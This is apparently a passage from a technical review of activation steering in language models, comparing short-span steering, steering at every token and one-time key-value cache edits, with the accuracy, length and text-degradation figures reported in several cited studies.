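The share of steered tokens affects behaviour and damage differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Fear needed more steering on Gemma, where steering about half of the tokens gave less than half of the gain in fearful text from steering 87%. Damage also depends on which tokens are steered. In *Right Token, Right Time*, a gate that skipped the tokens already closest to the target kept perplexity at 27.8 with 80% steered, compared with 39.9 for the random gate. A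 sum of separate errors could still explain this difference if some tokens tolerate steering much better than others.

### How much steering each position tolerates

Belitsky and colleagues write that steering at every step is fragile because its effect can amplify across both layers and time steps, and that a single edit to the cache avoids this. If the amplification over time were large, steering every generated token should break the text at a much lower strength than steering one position.

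In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that does not fit this expectation. They steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat towards concepts from a set of 100, using average-difference vectors like those of contrastive activation addition. Another language model labelled each output as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, for instance by nonsense or heavy repetition. Its labels matched a human's on 94% of a sample of 102 outputs. For each choice of steered positions, the table gives the smallest strength at which most outputs were corrupted.

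| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

The highest tolerable strength was the same when steering every generated token as when steering only the last prompt token. When steering all prompt tokens, it was only a tenth as high on Gemma and a sixteenth as high on Llama 2. The choice of positions can therefore matter far more than whether steering continues during generation.

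One likely reason is that prompt steering alters the model's representation of the whole prompt before it generates the first token, so every output token depends on that altered representation. When a researcher steers only the generated tokens, the prompt's cache entries stay intact, and altered entries accumulate one at a time. The first prompt token may also be especially sensitive. *A Coin Flip Per Token* cites earlier evidence that initial tokens disproportionately influence the rest of the context. Gao and colleagues do not test either explanation.

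The equal limits are weaker evidence against accumulation than they appear. Outputs had at most 32 tokens, which leaves little time for a loop to develop. The last prompt token directly shapes the first word of the answer, so it may be much more sensitive to steering than a typical generated token. The effects of steering up to 32 less sensitive tokens could then add up and produce the same limit. The comparison did not include a test that steered only one output token, which would settle this.

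Steering the prompt and the output together may do more damage than the sum of steering each alone. Suppose that damage is proportional to strength, that damage from different positions adds up, and that the text breaks at a fixed total. On Gemma, each unit of strength would then contribute 1/5 of that total through the prompt and 1/50 through the output, so steering all tokens would break the text at a strength of 1/(1/5 + 1/50), or about 4.5. The same calculation gives 4.7 for Llama 2. Both models reached the limit earlier, at 3. But the limits look rounded, and Gao and colleagues chose them to set the range for other experiments, so the difference justifies a finer test but isn't firm evidence of compounding.

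The limits also need to be reconciled with the random-gate results, where steering more tokens clearly did more damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* likewise found that the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell. Differences in steering strength may explain the discrepancy. If steering at one position is strong enough to ruin an answer, steering at more positions can do little further damage, whereas weaker steering can add errors at each position without breaking the text.

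### Steered text over many turns

The effects of steering have more time to accumulate in a conversation. *Improving Activation Steering*, a web page about a method for steering dialogue, describes a problem it calls "KV-cache contamination". In this account, the cache carries a local disturbance forward, making the text progressively less coherent over later turns.

The 20-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* supports part of this account. The share of fluent, on-subject replies fell to 28% of its starting value under contrastive activation addition. But it also fell from 91% to 71% under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, so some loss over 20 turns occurs without activation steering.

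Another steering method, Linear-AcT, fell from 52% to 37%. It kept 71% of its starting value, close to the 78% kept by the system prompt, so reusing steered cache entries did not always lead to collapse. The test covered only five concepts on Qwen3-8B, and each method's settings were chosen from the first turn alone. The strength that produces the best single reply may be too high for a conversation, even if a weaker setting would have remained stable.

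## Steering only a short span of tokens

Steering only the first few tokens of an answer often keeps most of the intended effect and does less damage than steering every token. Sometimes changing a single token's activations is enough. This works best when the behaviour depends on how the answer begins, such as refusing a request or working through a problem step by step. There is less evidence that it works for behaviours the model must keep up over thousands of tokens. The effect of a brief intervention could persist through the tokens the model generates or through the keys and values left in the cache, and experiments have separated these two routes only in special cases.

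### One altered token in place of a prompt

In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a user asks how to make a dangerous drug. They steered only the last token of the prompt towards safe behaviour. The model then generated "Sorry" and went on to refuse, with no further steering. After that word, almost any sensible continuation is a refusal. Later tokens could also attend to the altered position, the effect Belitsky and colleagues rely on when they edit the cache directly.

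A prompt works in a similar way. The user writes an instruction once, and the model attends to it throughout the answer. Zhu and Zhu therefore asked whether changing an existing token could have the same effect on attention as adding a new one. For one attention head, the output is

o = Σ a(j)·v(j) / Σ a(j), summed over all visible tokens j

where v(j) is the value stored at token j and a(j) is its attention weight before normalisation. Adding a prompt token p contributes a(p)·v(p) to the top of the fraction and a(p) to the bottom. Steering the last token n instead changes its weight to a′ and its value to v′. The two outputs are equal if

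a′ = a(n) + a(p)

v′ = [a(n)·v(n) + a(p)·v(p)] / [a(n) + a(p)]

For example, suppose the last token has a weight of 2 and the added token would have a weight of 3. To have the same effect as both tokens together, the altered token needs a weight of 5 and a value that is 40% the last token's original value and 60% the added token's.

The attention weight depends on the token's key, and the model computes the key and the value from the same residual stream, so one added vector has to produce both the right weight and the right value. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction in the stream changes how well the key matches the current query without changing the value. Moving the stream part of the way towards the prompt token's stream sets the value, and moving it along this extra direction adjusts the weight.

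The proof covers one query in one head of one layer, and it assumes a fixed context, in which the intervention leaves all other activations unchanged. In real generation, each new token has its own query, and both prompting and steering change the activations that follow. The same vector still gives an exact match for some other queries, and the error for the rest grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of exactly matched queries. This set tends to shrink with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens, because more weights have to stay in balance. Zhu and Zhu observed this pattern in the attention computations of OLMo 3 7B, which include normalisation and position encoding that the proof leaves out.

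The theorem therefore shows that a single altered token can imitate an instruction at one point in the computation, but not that ordinary steering vectors do so. A vector that matches one head may not match the others, and an exact match for all heads may not exist. When Zhu and Zhu solved for the best match across heads in OLMo 3 7B, the resulting vector pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary average-difference vector.

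### Trading duration against strength

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of positions, usually one or five. They tested it on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, comparing it with steering throughout the answer, prompting, and no intervention.

Three of the five tasks called for safe, positive or polite answers. In the other two, the model solved competition mathematics problems and had to end with the answer either in a box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the other two. They used two steering methods, ordinary addition and COAST, which rotates the activation towards the vector without changing the activation's length.

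For ordinary addition, they tried vectors 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times as long as a typical activation. They chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering achieved, and generally preserved more capability. On OLMo 3 7B, extending the span improved safety slightly but reduced accuracy by more. Increasing the steering strength partly made up for a shorter span, but under full steering it added little safety and reduced accuracy substantially. A short span is therefore often the better compromise, although full steering achieved stronger control in some settings. These results are consistent with *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, which reports less collapse under early-token steering.

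The comparison may be somewhat unfair to full steering because the tested strengths are spaced by factors of ten. If steering every token works best at a strength of 0.3, the test would have missed it. The test could also have missed the best strength for single-token steering, but a poorly chosen strength probably matters more when the intervention is applied hundreds of times.

Zhu and Zhu also derived how much stronger a single push must be to imitate repeated ones. If the researcher adds λ·v at a set of positions, the matching strength at a single position j is

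β = λ · (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on j)

If the steered positions together receive 40% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 5%, a single push at that token must be eight times as strong to match their effect. The match is exact if the vector changes only the values and not the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu compared single pushes of different strengths with a push at λ = 0.1 over 128 positions, and the strength predicted by this ratio gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

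The strength a single push needs to match full steering usually rises as the answer gets longer, because under full steering the steered positions together receive more attention, while any single position receives less. A push that matches full steering at token 20 will often be too weak at token 400. This may help preserve capability, since matching full steering perfectly would also reproduce its damage.

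### A trigger for step-by-step reasoning

The position of a brief intervention matters as much as its length. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), He, Xiong and colleagues asked six models to answer "directly without explanations", then tried to make them reason anyway by changing the activations only at the first generation step.

To find a direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features whose activity at the first step differed most between direct prompts and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then tested these features one by one and kept those that reliably had an effect. Both Llama models needed only one feature, while the others needed five or ten. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K,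 the set of arithmetic word problems, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, one step steered | Prompt asking for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
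| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering a single generation step was enough to make a model write dozens or hundreds of tokens of working. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", which often begins a worked solution.

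He and colleagues then moved the intervention to later steps in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier interventions were consistently more effective. With the single best feature, accuracy dropped sharply once the intervention missed the first step and soon approached the unsteered level. With the ten best features, the effect faded more gradually. This would be expected if the first token determines how the model continues, since the answer is nearly complete after the model has written "16". Some direct answers were only about three tokens long, so a late intervention often had nothing left to change.

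The feature's normal behaviour also suits a brief intervention. When the model reasoned without steering, the feature's activity peaked early in the answer and then fell quickly. The feature was more active under prompts that asked for reasoning, but among answers to the same kind of prompt, its activity did not predict which were correct. It seems to start the reasoning without affecting its quality.

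### Letting the push fade

A researcher can also reduce the strength gradually instead of stopping at a fixed token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used

α(t) = α · [1/(1 + ωt)]^k

where t counts generated tokens from zero, ω sets how soon the strength falls and k how steeply. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 2 at the eleventh. In practice this is a short span with a soft edge.

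Xie also tried to trigger reasoning with a sparse autoencoder feature in the base versions of Gemma 2. At a constant strength of 600, the 2-billion-parameter model produced useless text, "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy. With an initial strength of 400, the slower schedules (k = 1 or 2) did worse than the faster ones. The best result on GSM8K came at k = 3, where the 9-billion-parameter model answered 52.2% of questions correctly, compared with 22.4% without steering.

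The repeated "Since" can occur without any effect accumulating over time. A vector that makes "Since" the most likely first word may also make it the most likely second and third word. Steering every token then fails because it keeps promoting the opening of an answer after the answer has begun. This failure looks like compounding, but it ends as soon as the vector is no longer applied to those later tokens.

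Steering strength can also fade much more slowly. Zhu and Zhu tested an exponential decay that kept 37% of its initial strength after 128 tokens, a linear decay, and two rules that adjust the strength based on the model's current predictions or activations. These methods achieved more control than a short prefix in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

### Where a short span falls short

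A brief intervention has to cover the position where the model makes the relevant choice. In the tense experiment by Klerings and colleagues, adding the past-tense vector at the last prompt token failed, but adding it just before the generated verb worked. In a report with twenty verbs, the model would choose a tense twenty times, and steering the first choice may not determine the rest.

Whether steering a short span works also depends on the vector. He and colleagues repeated their first-step test with the average difference between activations under the two prompts, which is close to how most researchers build steering vectors. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% with this vector, almost as high as with the single feature. Gemma 3 4B rose only from 8.4% to 16.2%, and Qwen3 4B did not improve. A failed one-token test can therefore mean that the vector is poor, not that the span is too short.

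Steering also did little for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the six models' scores changed by between −9.1 and +3.0 percentage points. He and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A token limit may also have cut the models' answers short. The reasoning prompts lowered GPQA scores as well, and both Qwen models' answers to those prompts averaged about 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a limit near 512 cut most of them off. When He and colleagues tested a DeepSeek reasoning model that wrote over 3,500 tokens per question, first-step steering raised its score from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached with a reasoning prompt.

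Suppressing a behaviour may be harder than starting one, because the behaviour can return at any token. He et al. cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1% by suppressing 25 reasoning features while the model followed a reasoning prompt. They suppressed the features throughout the prompt and the answer, so the result does not show whether the effect of a brief suppression would have lasted.

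The largest gap in the evidence is for long texts. Zhu and Zhu limited the safe, positive and polite answers to 512 tokens, and they say that longer answers and tasks needing control at several stages require further tests. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with stories that contained about twelve main events on average. They steered OLMo 3.1 32B towards or away from events that change relationships between characters. At high strengths, the share of such events moved in the intended direction, with some loss of quality. But in all the steered conditions of the main experiment, they steered every token. Steering only a short span might affect only the first event, or it might set up a plot about a marriage and affect all the events.

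### When the first word explains the effect

For reasoning triggers, there is good evidence that most of the effect comes from the words themselves. Xie noticed that each steered model tended to start with a particular word, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one, and tried adding that word to the prompt without steering. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, counting an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

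| Model and test | Unsteered | Word added, no steering | Fading steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 68.3 | 70.8 |

One ordinary word reproduced nearly all of the improvement, so the altered activations may have done little beyond making the model choose that word. In a different task, Xie used an average-difference vector to steer a model to write JSON, a structured data format. Every answer began with "fastjson", and 97.6% followed the format. Adding "fastjson" to the prompt worked less well than steering, so a word alone does not always reproduce the effect. But the steering in that test did not fade, so its advantage could have come from directly altering activations at later tokens.

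Zhu and Zhu's results on mathematics tasks are harder to explain by the first word. They built the vectors from problems with and without an instruction about the final answer's format, and steered only at the start of the response. The models then wrote out their reasoning, within a limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole response, and the steering still affected the last line. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over plain ones, perhaps because the models are used to putting mathematical answers in boxes. The model could have attended to the altered position when it reached the last line, much as it would to a written instruction. It could also have adopted a plainer style from the beginning and kept to it. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

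In a more controlled experiment, the stored state started an effect that the text then continued. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activations at one token the model had just written to represent the opposite bit, but left the token itself unchanged.

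In one version of the task, 90% of next states followed the altered bit, as did about 86% of the states at each of the following three steps and 85% of the final answers. In a second version, the rates were 66% for next states and 72% for final answers. These figures cover only the runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, which were 77% of all runs in the first version and 46% in the second.

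The text was identical up to the edit, so the first wrong state must have come from the altered activations. In the second version, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the next prediction, removed 94% of the effect. Once the model has written the wrong state, the error is in the text, and a model trained to update the latest state will carry it forward, which is why the effect hardly faded over three steps. Ordinary prose has no such strict rule, so the effect may behave differently there.

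### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

Shih and colleagues also tested how far up the layers a model still depends on a steering vector. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for simple language tasks, such as translating a word from English to Spanish. At the last prompt token, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the added vector into some other representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

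Subtracting the added vector at an early layer removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when the vector was subtracted at layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen or 18–25 of 32 in Llama, so the model depended on the vector until late in the network. The vectors' size may be part of the reason. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the difference the task normally makes at that layer.

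In this result, "later" means a higher layer in the computation for the same token, not a later token. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at layer 8 and subtracts it at layer 20. Layers 8 to 19 have already computed keys and values from the altered stream, and those stay in the cache for every later token after the subtraction. The test therefore cannot show how long an effect lasts over an answer, or by which route it persists.

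The test could be adapted to time by steering one token, letting the model generate, say, 50 more, and then restoring the steered token's cache entries to their unsteered values. If the behaviour continued, it would no longer depend on the altered position, because the effect would by then be in the text or in the cache entries of later tokens.

### Crossing the text with the stored state

To measure the two routes separately, a researcher can combine each version of the text with each version of the stored state:

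| | Unsteered stored state | Steered stored state |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsteered text** | M(0,0): no intervention | M(0,1): state route only |
| **Steered text** | M(1,0): text route only | M(1,1): ordinary steering |

M is whatever the researcher measures afterwards, with steering switched off. The researcher fills the two mixed cells by replaying the steered text without the vector and the unsteered text with it. The effects are then

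text effect = M(1,0) − M(0,0)

state effect = M(0,1) − M(0,0)

interaction = M(1,1) − M(1,0) − M(0,1) + M(0,0)

An interaction of zero means the effects of the steered words and the steered cache add up, while a positive interaction means they reinforce each other, which would be a form of compounding.

Berg and Kaiser had models choose between a steered and an unsteered zone, and their experiments cover all four combinations of steered or unsteered text with steered or unsteered state. The interaction, which is the difference between the state effect with steered text and with unsteered text, was small. It was detectable in only three models, where it was 11–16% of the effect. The state could also override the text. When Berg and Kaiser reversed the vector while rebuilding the cache, a model could come to avoid a zone that it had described in positive words. The state effect remained when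 the passages were empty and the conversation contained only the zones' names.

In another of their tests, steering during one visit to a zone tended to have a larger effect than spreading the same total strength over several visits. A single strong intervention may therefore leave more in the cache than many weak ones. Each visit was a whole passage, though, which is far longer than a single token.

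The outcome was also a single choice made soon after the passages. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues that detected traces of a short intervention in the activations hundreds of tokens later, but a detectable trace need not affect what the model writes. No one appears to have run the crossed experiment on long free-running answers after steering for only one or five tokens.

The experiment would have to measure only the next prediction from each of the four combinations. If the model continued freely, a difference in the cache would soon change a word, and the routes would mix again. The researcher would therefore have to build the four combinations afresh at several points in the answer, say after 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. For Zhu and Zhu's mathematics tasks, the best point would be just before the final line, where the model chooses between boxing its answer and writing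 it in plain text.

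## Editing the key-value cache once

Cache steering changes the stored keys and values of one prompt token before the model writes its answer, and adds nothing after that. Belitsky and colleagues found that this single edit made answers about two to four times as long on average and often raised accuracy slightly. They argue that editing only once prevents the amplification that makes steering at every step unstable, but they did not measure amplification. Later tokens can still pass on the edit's influence, and an edit that is too strong can break the text.

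### How cache steering works

Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step before answering. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same example questions, followed by the same new question. In the positive prompt, the example answers include reasoning written by GPT-4o. In the negative prompt, they give only the final answer.
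2. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the key k and the value v of the last token in every layer ℓ.
3. They averaged the differences over N pairs:

S_k(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σ [k⁺(ℓ) − k⁻(ℓ)]

S_v(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σ [v⁺(ℓ) − v⁻(ℓ)]

4. For a new question, they let the model read the prompt and fill its cache as usual.
5. They then changed the cache at one position p, in every layer:

k′(ℓ, p) = k(ℓ, p) + c_k·S_k(ℓ)

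v′(ℓ, p) = v(ℓ, p) + c_v·S_v(ℓ)

6. The model generated its answer from the altered cache, with no further changes.

The edit works best at a token with the same role as the one that supplied the differences, usually the last token before the model's reply. The pass that writes this token's cache entry also produces the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so an edit made after that pass would come too late to affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral offset token, such as a newline. The model processes it after the edit, so the altered entry can influence the first word.

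The two strengths, c_k and c_v, have different effects. Let a(t, p) be the attention weight that token t gives to the edited position in one attention head. If the weights stay the same, editing the value changes that head's output by

a(t, p)·c_v·S_v(ℓ)

Doubling c_v therefore doubles the change. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linearity to make models follow a system prompt when a user's instruction conflicts with it. In the heads where the user's instruction has more influence, the method multiplies the cached values of the system's instruction by a number above 1 and those of the user's instruction by a number below 1. On one set of conflicts, this raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%.

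Editing the key instead multiplies the entry's attention weight, before normalisation, by

exp(c_k · q(t)·S_k(ℓ) / √d)

where q(t) is the current query and d is the number of coordinates in a key. If q(t)·S_k(ℓ)/√d equals 5, a strength of 0.3 multiplies the weight by 4.5, and a strength of 1 multiplies it by 148. Small changes in c_k can therefore have large effects. In nearly all the settings that Belitsky and colleagues chose by tuning, c_k was 0 and c_v was between 1 and 10, so their main results come almost entirely from edited values.

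### Accuracy, length and speed

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA and PIQA (everyday physics), and on GSM8K. The table shows the change in accuracy under greedy decoding, in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The prompt was "Let's think step by step", and the every-step method was contrastive activation addition.

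| Benchmark | Prompt | Every-step steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Cache steering raised scores in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, it helped four models and hurt two, and no score moved by more than 1.4 points. When the models sampled their answers at random, only 14 of the 24 combinations improved, including one of the six on GSM8K.

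On Llama 3.1 70B, cache steering raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9% on GPQA, exactly as much as the prompt did. On a subset of the MATH competition problems, it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

Answer length changed much more than accuracy did. Averaged over the four benchmarks, answers from Llama 3.1 8B grew from 156 to 297 tokens, and those from the smallest model from 74 to 294. On GSM8K, however, length hardly changed for most models. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to write out their working on such problems, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed there.

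A single edit can thus affect hundreds of tokens, but perhaps mainly by changing the first few words. In one example, the unsteered model began "The correct answer is B", while the steered model began "To understand why". An explanation follows naturally from the second opening, as with the reasoning triggers that He and colleagues tested. Belitsky and colleagues did not replay the steered answers with an unedited cache, so we can't tell from their results how much the edited entry contributed after the opening.

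Cache steering also adds almost no time to generation. On one H100, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, and about 15 with every-step steering. The gap between the two methods was wider when the H100 processed 16 prompts together. Adding a vector takes only a few thousand additions, while the rest of the step takes billions of operations, so most of the extra time in every-step steering probably comes from the software that interrupts the computation to add the vector.

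### Whether one edit avoids amplification

Belitsky and colleagues say that cache steering "avoids cascading effects" because the edited keys and values belong to a past token and no longer pass through the network.

Editing the key-value cache avoids double counting when a researcher edits several layers. Suppose the residual streams of the positive and negative prompts differ by 3 units at layer 10 and by 4 units at layer 11, because layer 10 passes on its 3 and adds 1. If the researcher adds both differences to one residual stream, the 3 units carry over and layer 11 receives about 7. This doesn't happen when the differences are added to the cache, because a past token's layer-11 entry doesn't depend on its layer-10 entry once both are cached.

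But every new token passes through all the edited layers and can attend to the altered entry in each one. The resulting small changes add up in the token's residual stream. The model then computes the token's own keys and values from that altered stream and caches them, and later tokens can attend to those too. Unlike an edit to a recurrent state, the original edit stays unchanged, but its influence spreads to new entries.

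In an invented two-layer example, the prompt has 100 tokens and the model attends equally to every entry. The edit raises one prompt token's layer-1 value by 1, and each layer-2 value copies any shift in its token's residual stream. At the hundredth generated token, reading the edited entry shifts the stream by 0.005. Reading the layer-2 entries of the generated tokens, which have inherited similar shifts, adds 0.0035. By the four-hundredth token, the direct shift is 0.002 and the inherited shift is 0.0032. The total shrinks more slowly than the share of attention on the edited entry, and most of it now comes from unedited entries. A real network has more layers, and its learned weights could make the inherited shifts reinforce or cancel one another.

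*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between equally correct numbers, shows that a brief edit can act through the cache even if the next token stays the same. The edit changed the output of one MLP, in layer 29, while the model read the prompt. The model then wrote the same first digit as without the edit but continued differently. Swapping all the affected keys and values at the edited position, in layers 30 to 35, between the edited and unedited runs reproduced the other run's continuation exactly. The architecture guarantees this when the text is fixed. Swapping only some of the entries had partial effects, so no single group of layers accounted for the whole influence.

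Evidence for the other half of the claim, that steering at every step builds up over time, is also limited. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards a persona at one late layer on every step. They compared the size of each push with how far the model moved over the next step. In their three main settings the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the movement was mostly in the opposite direction, so the pushes did not accumulate at that layer. Sun and colleagues describe this as a restoring response, but much of it follows from the architecture, because each new token starts a new residual stream. Their measurement does not cover buildup in the layers above.

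Belitsky and colleagues measured how sensitive accuracy is to the settings. On ARC-Challenge, the unsteered Llama 3.2 1B scored 53.7%. Varying the key strength from 0 to 0.4 made little difference, with a best score of 56.4% at 0.3. As the value strength rose from 1 to 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0% at 6 and fell below 52% above 8. For comparison, they chart in an appendix the accuracy of every-step steering for the same model across five layers and three strengths, on fewer questions.

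This comparison is evidence about how easy each method is to tune, but not about whether effects grow over an answer. A strong vector could lower accuracy just as sharply by ruining the first prediction. The strengths are also in different units, so tripling a vector added to the residual stream may be a larger change than raising a value strength from 1 to 6. Testing for amplification would require measuring the effect at successive tokens of the same fixed text, then in free-running generation.

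### When one edit is too strong

Belitsky and colleagues' own work provides one of the clearest counterexamples. They built five cache edits to make a 360-million-parameter model reason in different styles, and tested each on 20 questions. Three of the edits produced the intended style in 90–95% of answers. The edit meant to make answers start by stating a strategy made every answer begin with "Strategy:", but about half then repeated that word in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that this edit was too strong, since they had not tuned the strength for each style.

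The edited cache entry remains available after the model writes "Strategy:", so it can promote the same word again. Each repeat in the text then makes another more likely. A single edit can therefore cause a loop without being renewed at every step.

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) found a sharper limit when editing cached values. Pustovit derived the edits from 30 pairs of code examples, with one example in each pair careful about errors and the other careless. Pustovit then counted the error-handling patterns in the answers to 15 programming tasks and checked whether the code was syntactically valid.

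| Strength | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, valid code | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Llama 3.1 8B, valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 27% |

Qwen wrote valid code on every task at a strength of 2 but on only three tasks at a strength of 3. A sudden breakdown as strength increases is therefore not evidence that a method applies its vector repeatedly. Putting the code examples in the prompt as text was safer and more effective, scoring 3.67 with Qwen and 3.80 with Llama.

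An edit can also make answers less accurate even when the output is still valid. In another test, Qwen answered questions from facts in its cache while an edit made its style more formal. Accuracy stayed at 72–73% for edit strengths up to 0.7 but fell to 40.5% at a strength of 2.

When Pustovit edited the keys as well as the values, the share of valid code fell to 27% at a strength of only 1. Pustovit's explanation is that the model rotates keys, but not values, according to their position, so adding keys from different positions mixes content with position. This may also help explain why Belitsky and colleagues usually did best with a key strength of 0. Their positive prompts were longer than their negative ones, so the last tokens had different positions.

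Researchers can also renew a cache edit at every step. Sun and colleagues had the model play a terse nurse, but after each step they overwrote its cache with one from a separate run in which it played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. Replacing all layers produced more of the graduate's typical phrases, but also repetition such as "three months, three months, three months". Distinct words made up 65% of the text when they replaced all layers, 77% when they replaced only layers 9–20, and 39% when they replaced only the late layers. In a check of only three samples over 150 tokens, repetition stayed roughly constant, which suggests that even continual edits to much of the cache can damage the text without the damage growing.

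### Many edits at paragraph breaks

*VERS* directly measures how much edited cache entries affect later tokens. Its method shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by making them less likely to recheck their work. The steering vector comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds an activation from the description.

The paper uses 35 points in a single correct solution where the model was about to express doubt, with words such as "Wait" or "But". At each point i, the description ended with a prediction of the coming doubt. A fixed sentence replaced that ending, predicting that the solution would simply continue. The vector is then

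δ(i) = R(edited description) − R(original description)

N = average of δ(i)/‖δ(i)‖, rescaled to length 1

where R is the model that rebuilds activations. During generation, the method adds N at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, starting after token 256:

h′(t) = h(t) + α·‖h(t)‖·N

At α = 1, the steering vector is as long as the activation it changes. Steering at this strength reduced the number of tokens the 1.7-billion-parameter model generated on the full GSM8K test by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On hard competition problems, it reduced tokens by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, perhaps because more of the checks were necessary. Even when applied only at paragraph breaks, steering can be too strong. At α = 2, the 235-billion-parameter model ran to its token limit in 39% of its answers to the hard problems.

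An earlier version of the vector suppressed doubt equally well from the start of an answer to its fiftieth paragraph. Because a new intervention preceded each paragraph, this shows that repeated interventions kept working, but not that any single one lasted.

Replaying 789 answers with and without steering isolates the lasting effect. For tokens that did not directly follow a steered break, the median ratio between a token's probabilities with and without steering was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of about 1.9 million were above 10. The edited entries changed most later predictions very little, and these figures show no sign of widespread runaway growth through the cache.

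Small average changes can still matter in free generation. The answers averaged about 2,450 tokens, so 0.9% means that about 22 tokens per answer changed in probability by more than a fifth. If one of them falls where the reasoning could continue in different ways, the rest of the answer may change. Rare errors can also become more common without changing the ratio much. If the probability of the right token drops from 99% to 90%, the ratio is 0.91, which counts as a small change, but the chance of choosing another token rises from 1% to 10%.

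### Why sparse edits may not predict dense ones

In the replay, the steered breaks made up about 1% of tokens. If the model attended equally to every entry, about 1% of its attention would go to edited entries and the rest to entries that were not directly edited. Steering at every step of a long answer would edit nearly all the entries outside the prompt, leaving few normal entries to dilute the effect. The damage could grow faster than the number of edits if the steered entries reinforce one another, or more slowly if normalisation limits their combined effect.

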